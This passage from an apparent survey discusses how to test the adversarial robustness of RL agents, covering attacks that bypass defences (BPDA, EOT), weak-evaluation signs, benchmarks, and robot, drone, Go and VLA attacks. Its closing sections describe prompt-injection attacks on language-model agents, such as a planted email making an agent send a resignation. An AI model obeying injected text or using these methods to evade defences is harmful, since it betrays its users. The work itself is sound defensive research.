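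Many defences contain a step that blocks gradients. For example, a defence might round each number in the observation to one of 16 levels before passing it to the policy. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. Attackers usually get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real rounding step to compute the policy's output, but replace it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. For rounding and many denoisers, that function can be g(x) = x.

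Random defences need a different remedy. If the defence draws a random number r at each decision, a perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n draws:

∇ E[f(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x, rᵢ)

The attack then searches for a perturbation that does harm on average. Tramèr and colleagues describe both tools as standard, and a tester can use either one in any gradient-based attack on agents, including the actor in PA-AD.

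The detector and denoiser of Xiong and colleagues show what an attack on several components involves. Let d(o) be the denoiser's output, which the policy receives only when the detector raises an alarm. An attacker who knows this can run two searches at each step:

- minimise Q(s, π(o)) over observations in B(s) that raise no alarm
- minimise Q(s, π(d(o))) over observations in B(s) that raise one

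It then shows whichever observation gives the lower value. Xiong and colleagues argue that the random sampling inside their autoencoders naturally hinders attacks. An attacker can counter this randomness by averaging over draws, as in expectation over transformation (EOT).

Both autoencoders also have a memory, so an observation shown now affects which later ones raise an alarm. The two searches do not account for this, but a learned attacker could exploit it, for example by increasing the error so slowly that each observation looks normal after the previous one.

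SA-RL needs no gradients, so a tester can attack such a defence by placing the detector, the denoiser and the policy together inside the attacker's environment. The attacker then learns from the complete system's behaviour. For the strongest attack, the attacker should also receive the contents of the defence's memory, because an observation's effect can depend on what came before.

### Signs that a test is too weak

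In the 2021 tests on Hopper, the SA-PPO agent's return was 3705 without an attack, 2710 under random noise, and 3789 under the critic attack. The critic attack could have produced the same observations as the random noise, so it was searching in the wrong direction. Its failure is not evidence that the agent is robust, and the RS attack, which learns its own value estimate, cut the return to 1130.

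The pattern came back in 2026. The new SA-PPO agent on Hopper scored 2835 under random noise and 3662 under the critic attack.

Other signs are also easy to find in a table of results:

- Attacks raise the return. SA-PPO on Ant earned 4292 without an attacker in 2021, but 4986 under random noise, 4805 under the critic attack and 4662 under MAD. Showing the true state would have done more damage than any of these.
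- The attacked score equals the clean score exactly. For agents trained against the critic attack, Zhang and colleagues list the same average and standard deviation on Walker2d with and without that attack, and again on Ant. Either the attack changed nothing or somebody copied the wrong figure.
- A per-step attack does more harm than a learned one, as RS did to BARPO on Hopper.
- A longer search does less harm than a shorter one.
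- The return falls below a certified bound by more than sampling error can explain, which means that the proof or the program contains a mistake.

None of these signs proves that the policy is fragile. They show that the attack needs repair before its result can count as evidence.

### How much the numbers can vary

The average of n episodes has a standard error of

standard deviation / √n

The ordinary PPO agent that Li, Lv and colleagues trained on Ant had an average clean return of 5381, with a standard deviation of 1308 over 50 episodes. The standard error is 1308/√50 = 185, so the agent's true average probably lies between about 5020 and 5740. If two agents both vary this much, a difference of less than about 500 points between their averages could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 50 would take nearly 700 episodes.

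On Hopper, BARPO's lowest return was 54 points above SA-PPO's. The standard error of the difference is about 40, so this does not show that BARPO is better. On Walker2d, BARPO led WocaR, the next best, by 1635 points. The standard error there is about 220, so random variation between episodes cannot explain the lead.

Averages can also hide how much results vary between episodes. Under the PA-AD attack, SA-PPO earned an average of 997 points on Walker2d, with a standard deviation of 1152. A standard deviation larger than the average suggests that the robot falls early in most episodes and walks much further in a few, so hardly any episode scores near 997. The share of episodes in which the robot falls would be more informative than the average.

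The bias from picking the lowest of many noisy scores can be large. Suppose each of 200 attackers leaves the agent with a true average score of 2000. If every measured score has a standard error of 185, the lowest of the 200 will be about 1490 on average, which is 510 points too low purely because of noise. The bias grows with the number of attackers, so an agent tested against 200 would look worse than an identical one tested against 20.

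This bias makes a defence look weaker than it is. An incomplete search for attacks has the opposite effect, but the two errors may not cancel, and only the bias is simple to correct. To do so, the tester can run the ten most damaging attackers on new episodes, choose the worst of them, and estimate its effect on a third set of episodes.

Li, Lv and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, show only the median agent, which hides the failures. If eight of 17 training runs produced agents that collapsed under attack, the median agent would be the worst of the nine that didn't. A designer who trained a single agent by that method would still have almost an even chance of getting one that collapsed.

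Tuning can also favour the defence. Zhang and colleagues chose the weight of SA-PPO's penalty by the median agent's lowest return across a set of attacks, then reported results under those same attacks. It would be fairer to choose the weight using one set of attacks and report results under another.

Reporting results for every agent takes a lot of compute. Each PA-AD attacker on Ant takes almost four hours to train, so training 50 against each of 17 agents would take about 133 days on one older graphics card. A faster plan is to train five attackers against every agent, which takes about two weeks, and then all 50 against the three agents that did worst. The first stage shows how much the agents differ, and the second focuses the search for the worst case on the agents most likely to produce it.

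### Two benchmarks from 2026

A shared benchmark could remove some of the disagreement between papers. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) offer a software library of attacks, defences and policies that can be combined with one another. They tested six agents in two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving on a highway. Each agent faced three attacks and a clean run under each of eight defence options, which makes 192 combinations. Each combination ran for 600 episodes.

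The attacks are FGSM, PGD and a method that alters only the few most influential numbers in the observation. None of them learns, so the results don't show how well the defence works against an attacker who plans ahead. The library also computes each attack on the undefended policy and applies the defence afterwards, so the tests are not adaptive.

This matters for the defence that Mohan and colleagues recommend most, averaging the last three observations. On LunarLander under PGD, it raised the score of an agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions, from 0.590 to 0.752, where 1 is the clean level. Averaging removes two thirds of an error that appears in a single observation but none of an error that stays the same for three steps, so an attacker who knew about the averaging could hold its perturbation steady. The averaging also cut the SAC agent's score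 in the highway simulator to about 0.54, although the attacks had hardly affected that agent without it.

The score is the area under the curve of return against ε, divided by the area the policy would have if it kept its clean return at every budget. With the benchmark's five budgets (0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05) and straight lines between the points, the largest budget has a weight of only 25%. A policy that kept its clean return up to 0.025 and had zero return at 0.05 would still score 0.75. For agents with discrete actions, ε limits the largest change to any one observation value, while for those with continuous actions it limits the ℓ2 norm of the whole change. The same ε therefore allows a much smaller attack on the SAC agents than on the others.

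Several results show signs of a weak test. The DQN agent on LunarLander scored 0.793 under one step of FGSM and 0.848 under ten steps of PGD. Mohan and colleagues conclude that a single step is enough to do harm, but that does not explain why ten steps did less. A more likely reason is that the loss both attacks maximise is a poor predictor of how much return the agent loses.

The PPO agent in the highway simulator scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defence, even with a detector that cut the SAC agent's score in the same simulator to about 0.16. An agent that takes the same actions whatever it observes would produce this result. Feeding the PPO agent random observations would quickly test whether it does this.

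The benchmark's most useful finding, which does not depend on an adaptive attack, is that some defences did more harm than the attacks. On LunarLander, clipping unusual values or replacing suspicious observations pushed the DQN agent's score below zero, while the attacks alone never took it below 0.79. A defence that does this much harm against a weak attacker is unusable, regardless of how it performs against a strong one.

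In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of agent, a world-model agent, which learns to predict how its task will unfold and trains its policy partly on imagined episodes. They attacked four such agents, all variants of Dreamer, on 20 simulated control tasks in which the agent observes camera images. Their five attacks use the agent's gradients to change its action probabilities, make its actions more random, lower its value estimate, disturb its memory, or make its predictions disagree with what it infers from the image.

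No attack was always the strongest here either. Across 80 pairs of agent and task, lowering the value estimate did the most damage in 32, making actions more random in 28, and changing the action probabilities, the nearest equivalent of MAD, in only 12. In 2020, an attack on the value estimate had barely affected an ordinary PPO agent on Walker2d, so an attack that fails on one kind of agent may be among the best on another.

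The benchmark does include adaptive attacks on simple image filters, using approximations like BPDA and EOT. Zhang, Tan and colleagues measure how much of the lost return a filter restores:

recovery = (return with filter − return without filter) / (clean return − return without filter)

where both of the returns being compared are under attack. JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most when the attacker ignored them, and lost much of that benefit when the attacker took them into account. The drop in recovery, which they call the adaptive gap, is easy to misread. If a filter's recovery falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the gap is 0.4, while a useless filter that recovers nothing in either case has a gap of zero. The recovery under adaptive attack is the number that matters. Adding random noise had a small gap for this reason, since it had recovered little in the first place.

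Zhang, Tan and colleagues also varied the timing of the attacks on four of the tasks. The most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, scored an average of 0.75 when they attacked only the first half of each episode and 0.81 when they attacked only the second half. They attribute the difference to false observations that linger in the agent's memory. But an early mistake also puts the robot in a worse position, which would produce the same pattern in an agent with no memory. Restoring the correct memory halfway through the episode, while leaving the robot where it was, would separate the two causes.

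These scores are higher than worst-case scores would be. R2-Dreamer's overall score of 0.61 on the robot-arm tasks is an average over six conditions, one of which is random noise. Under the most damaging of the five attacks it scored 0.47, which is itself an average over one-step and ten-step versions of the attack. The 20 runs behind each result vary the test episodes, so they do not measure how much separately trained copies of an agent would differ.

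All five attacks choose each perturbation separately, so ARB4WM, like RoAd-RL, lacks a learned attacker that plans over the episode. Zhang, Tan and colleagues point to WMAttack, which automatically searches over attack types, budgets, numbers of steps and timing, and finds stronger combinations than people had picked by hand. Such a search could replace much of the trial and error in testing. But it can only combine the attacks it starts with, so a tester still has to work out how a new defence might fail and add an attack that exploits it.

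## Results on robots, Go programs and language-model agents

Outside simulated benchmarks, an attacker can rarely change every number in an observation by up to ε. A walking robot's estimate of its tilt may be off by a few degrees, a delivery drone may receive wrong positions from its neighbours, and an email assistant reads any email a stranger sends. Researchers have trained agents against attacks in each of these settings, but only some then trained a new attacker against those agents.

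### A walking robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked neural controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One of these controllers had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in underground spaces, and it rarely fails in the field. The attacker had three channels:

- an error of up to 3° in the robot's estimate of its orientation
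- false walking commands of up to 0.5 metres per second, or 0.5 radians per second for turning
- forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet, in simulation only

Each of these could change by at most a tenth of its maximum in one 0.02-second step. The 3° limit is realistic, since the robot's orientation estimate was off by almost that much on a flat indoor floor.

Shi and colleagues trained the attacker with PPO, as in SA-RL, but penalised it for every step the robot stayed up and gave it small bonuses for tilting, shaking and overloaded joints. They had first used the robot's reward with the sign reversed, but that attacker never toppled the robot. A fall gives the robot zero reward from then on, whereas bad walking keeps incurring penalties, so an attacker rewarded only for lowering the return does better by keeping the robot stumbling.

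An attacker that used only false orientation and false commands made the robot fall in simulation. The same attack made the physical robot lose its balance, and a safety stop cut in before it hit the ground. When Shi and colleagues scaled the orientation error down to 2°, the attack failed both in simulation and on the physical robot. An attacker trained for the 2° limit might do better than this scaled-down attack, so errors that small are not necessarily safe.

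Attackers limited to any one of the three channels, including false observations, failed to topple the robot, but every combination of two channels succeeded. This controller would therefore have passed a test that used only observation attacks.

Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller in simulation, replacing its usual random disturbances with the learned attacker 5% of the time. New attackers failed to make the retrained controller fall in simulation or on the physical robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The robot followed its speed commands about as accurately as before, with changes of less than 0.01 metres per second on four kinds of terrain.

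This is the most encouraging result on a physical machine, but its strength as evidence depends on how thoroughly the new attackers searched for weaknesses. Shi and colleagues found that each attacker's training run settles on one way of making the robot fail, so an unsuccessful attack run leaves other weaknesses untested.

Their experiment on a simpler controller shows how that can happen. The first attacker could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons, but could push sideways in only one direction. It toppled the robot every time, whereas four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials. After retraining, a new attacker that could push both ways toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing in the direction the first could not. The retraining therefore did not carry over to pushes from the opposite side, although it did not fail against the attack it was meant for.

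People were less effective than the learned attacker at making the robot fall. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple a robot running the simpler controller by joystick, and three succeeded. The robot lasted 4 seconds on average against the best of them and 1.4 seconds against a learned attacker with similar handicaps.

### Robots that follow written instructions

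A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. These models mostly learn from recorded demonstrations, without a simulator in the training loop, so a developer cannot simply alternate between training the model and training an attacker.

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) worked around this by adding two terms to the training loss. The first uses PGD to find the small change to a recorded action that the model handles worst, and trains the model on the changed action as well as the original. The second, much like a smoothness penalty, penalises the model for acting differently when an image or instruction changes but its meaning doesn't. A selection rule keeps training focused on whichever kind of disturbance currently does the most harm.

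The model, which was trained starting from π₀, was tested on 17 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, dead pixels, reworded instructions and noise in the arm's movements. In simulation, its average success rate was 12.6 percentage points higher than π₀'s. On a physical arm, it was 65.6 points higher when both models had learned from 25 demonstrations and 30 points higher when they had learned from 100.

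The gains are large, but none of the 17 disturbances comes from an attacker that learns or plans. Guo and colleagues also found that π₀ was more vulnerable to noise in the arm's actions than to disturbed images. Action noise of 2.5% of the permitted range cut its success to 52.4%, and noise of 5% cut it to zero, while disturbed observations did serious harm only at high levels. *RobustVLA* (2025), a different method with the same name, fine-tunes such a model by reinforcement learning. Its tests also use preset disturbances, such as shifted, rotated or partly covered images.

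Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, let the attacker watch only the beginning of a run. The attacker uses those frames to design a single image patch, which then stays in view for the rest of the run. It places the patch where the model's attention is concentrated, and optimises it to make the model lose track of the objects in the instruction and to make the arm's path bend more. The patch significantly reduced task success in simulation and on real robots.

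A patch can completely change the pixels it covers but leaves the rest untouched, so training on blur and slight noise gives no particular reason to expect resistance to it. An obvious next experiment would be to run this attack on the models of Guo and colleagues, fitting the patch to each defended model.

### Drones that share their positions

Small delivery drones avoid one another by broadcasting their positions from satellite navigation. Among tall buildings these positions can be wrong by 10 to 60 metres, and an attacker can falsify them. A single source of error can corrupt a drone's own position and those of all its neighbours at the same time.

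Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, trained a policy that adjusts each drone's speed to keep it clear of the others. During training, the attacker replaces the true observation s with probability R. The false observation is

o = s − κ · sign(∇V(s))

where V is the policy's value function and κ sets a separate limit for each number. This is FGSM aimed at the value estimate, so it takes one gradient calculation and needs no second learner. In a simulation of dense traffic, the trained policy had almost no collisions with R up to 35%, and did better than a policy trained without the attacker.

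The formula searches for the observation with the lowest value, as did the 2020 attack that barely affected Walker2d, so it makes the traffic look dangerous. A drone whose observations show an imminent collision will probably just slow down. The opposite error, in which a close neighbour looks far away, is more worrying.

A few months later, two of the same researchers, Zongo and Wei (2026), studied the more dangerous error in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*. They assumed an attacker that makes aircraft look farther apart than they are and makes approaching aircraft look as if they were moving apart. Their filter computes the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the received positions and passes it to an ordinary policy, which is not retrained. At the recommended setting, the filter places two drones up to 84 metres closer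 together in the policy's input than their received positions indicate.

Near collisions (drones passing within 100 metres of each other) fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode on average across all attack levels, and from 0.67 to 0.08 at full attack strength. A second filter, which used the same worst-case estimate to overrule the policy's actions, made almost no difference. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the policy having learned to resolve encounters over many steps, while the filter considered only the next one.

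With accurate positions, near collisions rose from 0.02 per episode without the observation filter to 0.08 with it. Over 100 episodes, that is about two near collisions compared with eight, a difference that could be due to chance. False alarms could also explain it, since a drone that brakes unnecessarily may get in another's way.

An attacker that took the filter into account could also exploit false alarms. It could make distant traffic look close, and the filter would make it look closer still. The attacker in these tests follows a fixed rule that ignores the filter. Zongo and Wei assumed that headings were correct, and they point out that an attacker able to falsify them could defeat the filter by making a head-on approach look like a crossing. The natural test would be a learned attacker facing the policy and filter together.

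### Go: nine rounds of attack and defence

The most thorough test of repeated adversarial training comes from the board game Go. The attacker is an opponent making legal moves, and the defending program always observes the board correctly. The results are therefore evidence about whether an agent trained against learned attackers can withstand a new one, but not about robustness to norm-bounded noise.

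*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacker that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. It plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits, but the attacker beats it even at ten million. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, and the attacker captures the ring. A human can learn to win the same way. The attacking program itself loses to amateurs.

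KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. They then tested it against new attackers, which could query KataGo's network but could not access its gradients.

They also ran their own version of alternating training for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. As a third defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, in case the convolutional design was causing the vulnerability.

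| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 512 | A new trick that involves no ring | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring attack | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | Ring attack, trained separately | 81% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | The same attacker | 4% |
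| Nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring attack from the ninth round | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring attack | 78% |

The new trick makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stops it from recapturing. Training the attacker that learned this trick took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round program took less than 5%, and the attacker from the ninth round took 26%.

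After each round of training, the new KataGo usually beat the latest attacker and all the earlier ones when given enough search, so the two sides were not stuck in the kind of cycle that can trap two learners in the two-state task. Instead, KataGo failed to generalise. All the attackers in the nine rounds used some form of ring, and the rings differed in their size, their position and the stones inside them. A human who knows the trick can handle all of these about equally easily, but KataGo had to learn them more or less one at a time.

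The training still helped. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of its games once the nine-round KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and training the attacker further did not help it. At that level of search, the original attacker eventually beat the undefended KataGo 97% of the time. An operator who can run a lot of search is therefore better off with the nine-round program, although the ninth-round attacker's results show that search alone does not remove the vulnerability.

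Three of the attackers from earlier rounds did poorly against the version of KataGo they had trained against. The ninth attacker beat every version, so Tseng and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to attackers that got stuck in training. Someone who stopped testing after one of those failures might have wrongly concluded that the defence had worked.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation needed. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a robust program, if someone finds a way to generate varied attacks with less computation.

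### Why text has no natural ε

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to open web pages or send emails. Its observations are the tools' outputs, and outsiders can write part of them. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping the agent will obey them instead of its user. The injected text usually stays in the agent's working context, so it can affect every later step.

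No one has found a good equivalent of ε for such attacks. Adding the word "not" to a sentence changes only a few characters but can reverse its meaning, while reformatting a whole page may change nothing that matters. Often the attacker writes the whole text, such as an email, so there is no original to measure from. Distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text, do not solve the problem either. When researchers rewarded an automated attacker for producing texts that were far apart on this measure, it changed the capitalisation or added irrelevant sentences and kept using the same attack.

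A threat model for text therefore has to limit instead which parts of the observation the attacker can write, how long the text may be and how many attempts the attacker gets. The agent cannot protect itself by ignoring suspicious observations, because an email that contains an attack may also contain the information its user asked for.

An injected instruction does not change what the user wants, so the right action is usually the same with or without it. This helps the defender, and it is roughly the condition that Li and colleagues' ISA-MDP imposes. The condition fails when the attacker plants a false fact, such as a wrong bank account number on an invoice, and training an agent to ignore instructions does not help against this.

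### Training agents on injections found by a learned attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the loop that the company uses for the agent in its web browser.

1. An attacker, itself a language model, proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the injection, repeating the simulation several times before it commits to a final version.
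4. Reinforcement learning makes successful attacks more likely.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that still work, and uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

As with SA-RL, reinforcement learning suits this problem because the harm may come many steps after the agent reads the text. In OpenAI's example, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. The attacker also has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's full reasoning.

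OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025. It described how the loop works but published no success rates from before or after the training, so readers can't judge how well it works. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. Brave, a rival browser company, considers all AI-powered browsers vulnerable, according to Fortune (2025).

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran each of two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and collected every injection that worked. They then retrained the models in two ways. Imitation training teaches the model to act on the attacked text as it had on the clean text. Reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one.

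The test used 40 combinations from a different benchmark and three attacks not used in training. One attack used a fixed set of injections, and the other two searched for a new injection for each task, with about 250 attempts. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack and the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed without an attacker.

| Model and training attacker | Combinations broken in training | Best attack after imitation | Best attack after RL | Ordinary tasks: before, after imitation, after RL |
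|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33% | 15.0% | 27.5% | 62%, 49%, 55% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 69% | 12.5% | 47.5% | 62%, 54%, 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 25% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 40%, 15%, 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 27% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 40%, 16%, 26% |

New attacks still succeeded against every retrained model, in 5 to 19 of the 40 cases. Imitation training resulted in the lowest attack success rate but reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most. The Llama model lost more than half of its usefulness, and an agent that completes few tasks is also harder to hijack.

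PISmith broke twice as many combinations as RL-Hammer on the Qwen model, but training on PISmith's attacks gave the worse defence in three of the four comparisons. Only one of those three gaps is large, with 19 successful attacks after training on PISmith's attacks and 11 after training on RL-Hammer's. The other two are differences of one or two cases. These results suggest only that a more successful attacker did not reliably produce a better defence.

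He and colleagues suspect that both attackers kept reusing a few tricks in new wording. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, then measured how well the collected tricks explained an unseen set of attacks. For RL-Hammer and PISmith, this score soon stopped rising, although both attackers kept finding injections that worked. Many of the attacks on Go programs were likewise variations on one idea.

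The paper's own method, PIPETTE, gives the attacker extra reward for a successful injection that the known tricks do not explain. It also trains the agent with feedback on individual words instead of a single judgment of the whole task. After this training, the two search attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases on the three models tested, and the agents completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before.

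These last figures are the developers' own, and the searches start afresh on each task. A harder test would train a new attacker on the finished agent, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) sets out such a test, with a separate small attacker trained by reinforcement learning for each defended model. The attacker then gets eight attempts at each of 108 new examples. The measured success rate depends on whether the tester counts attempts or examples. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the attacker would fail on 90% of attempts but break about 57% of the examples at least once.
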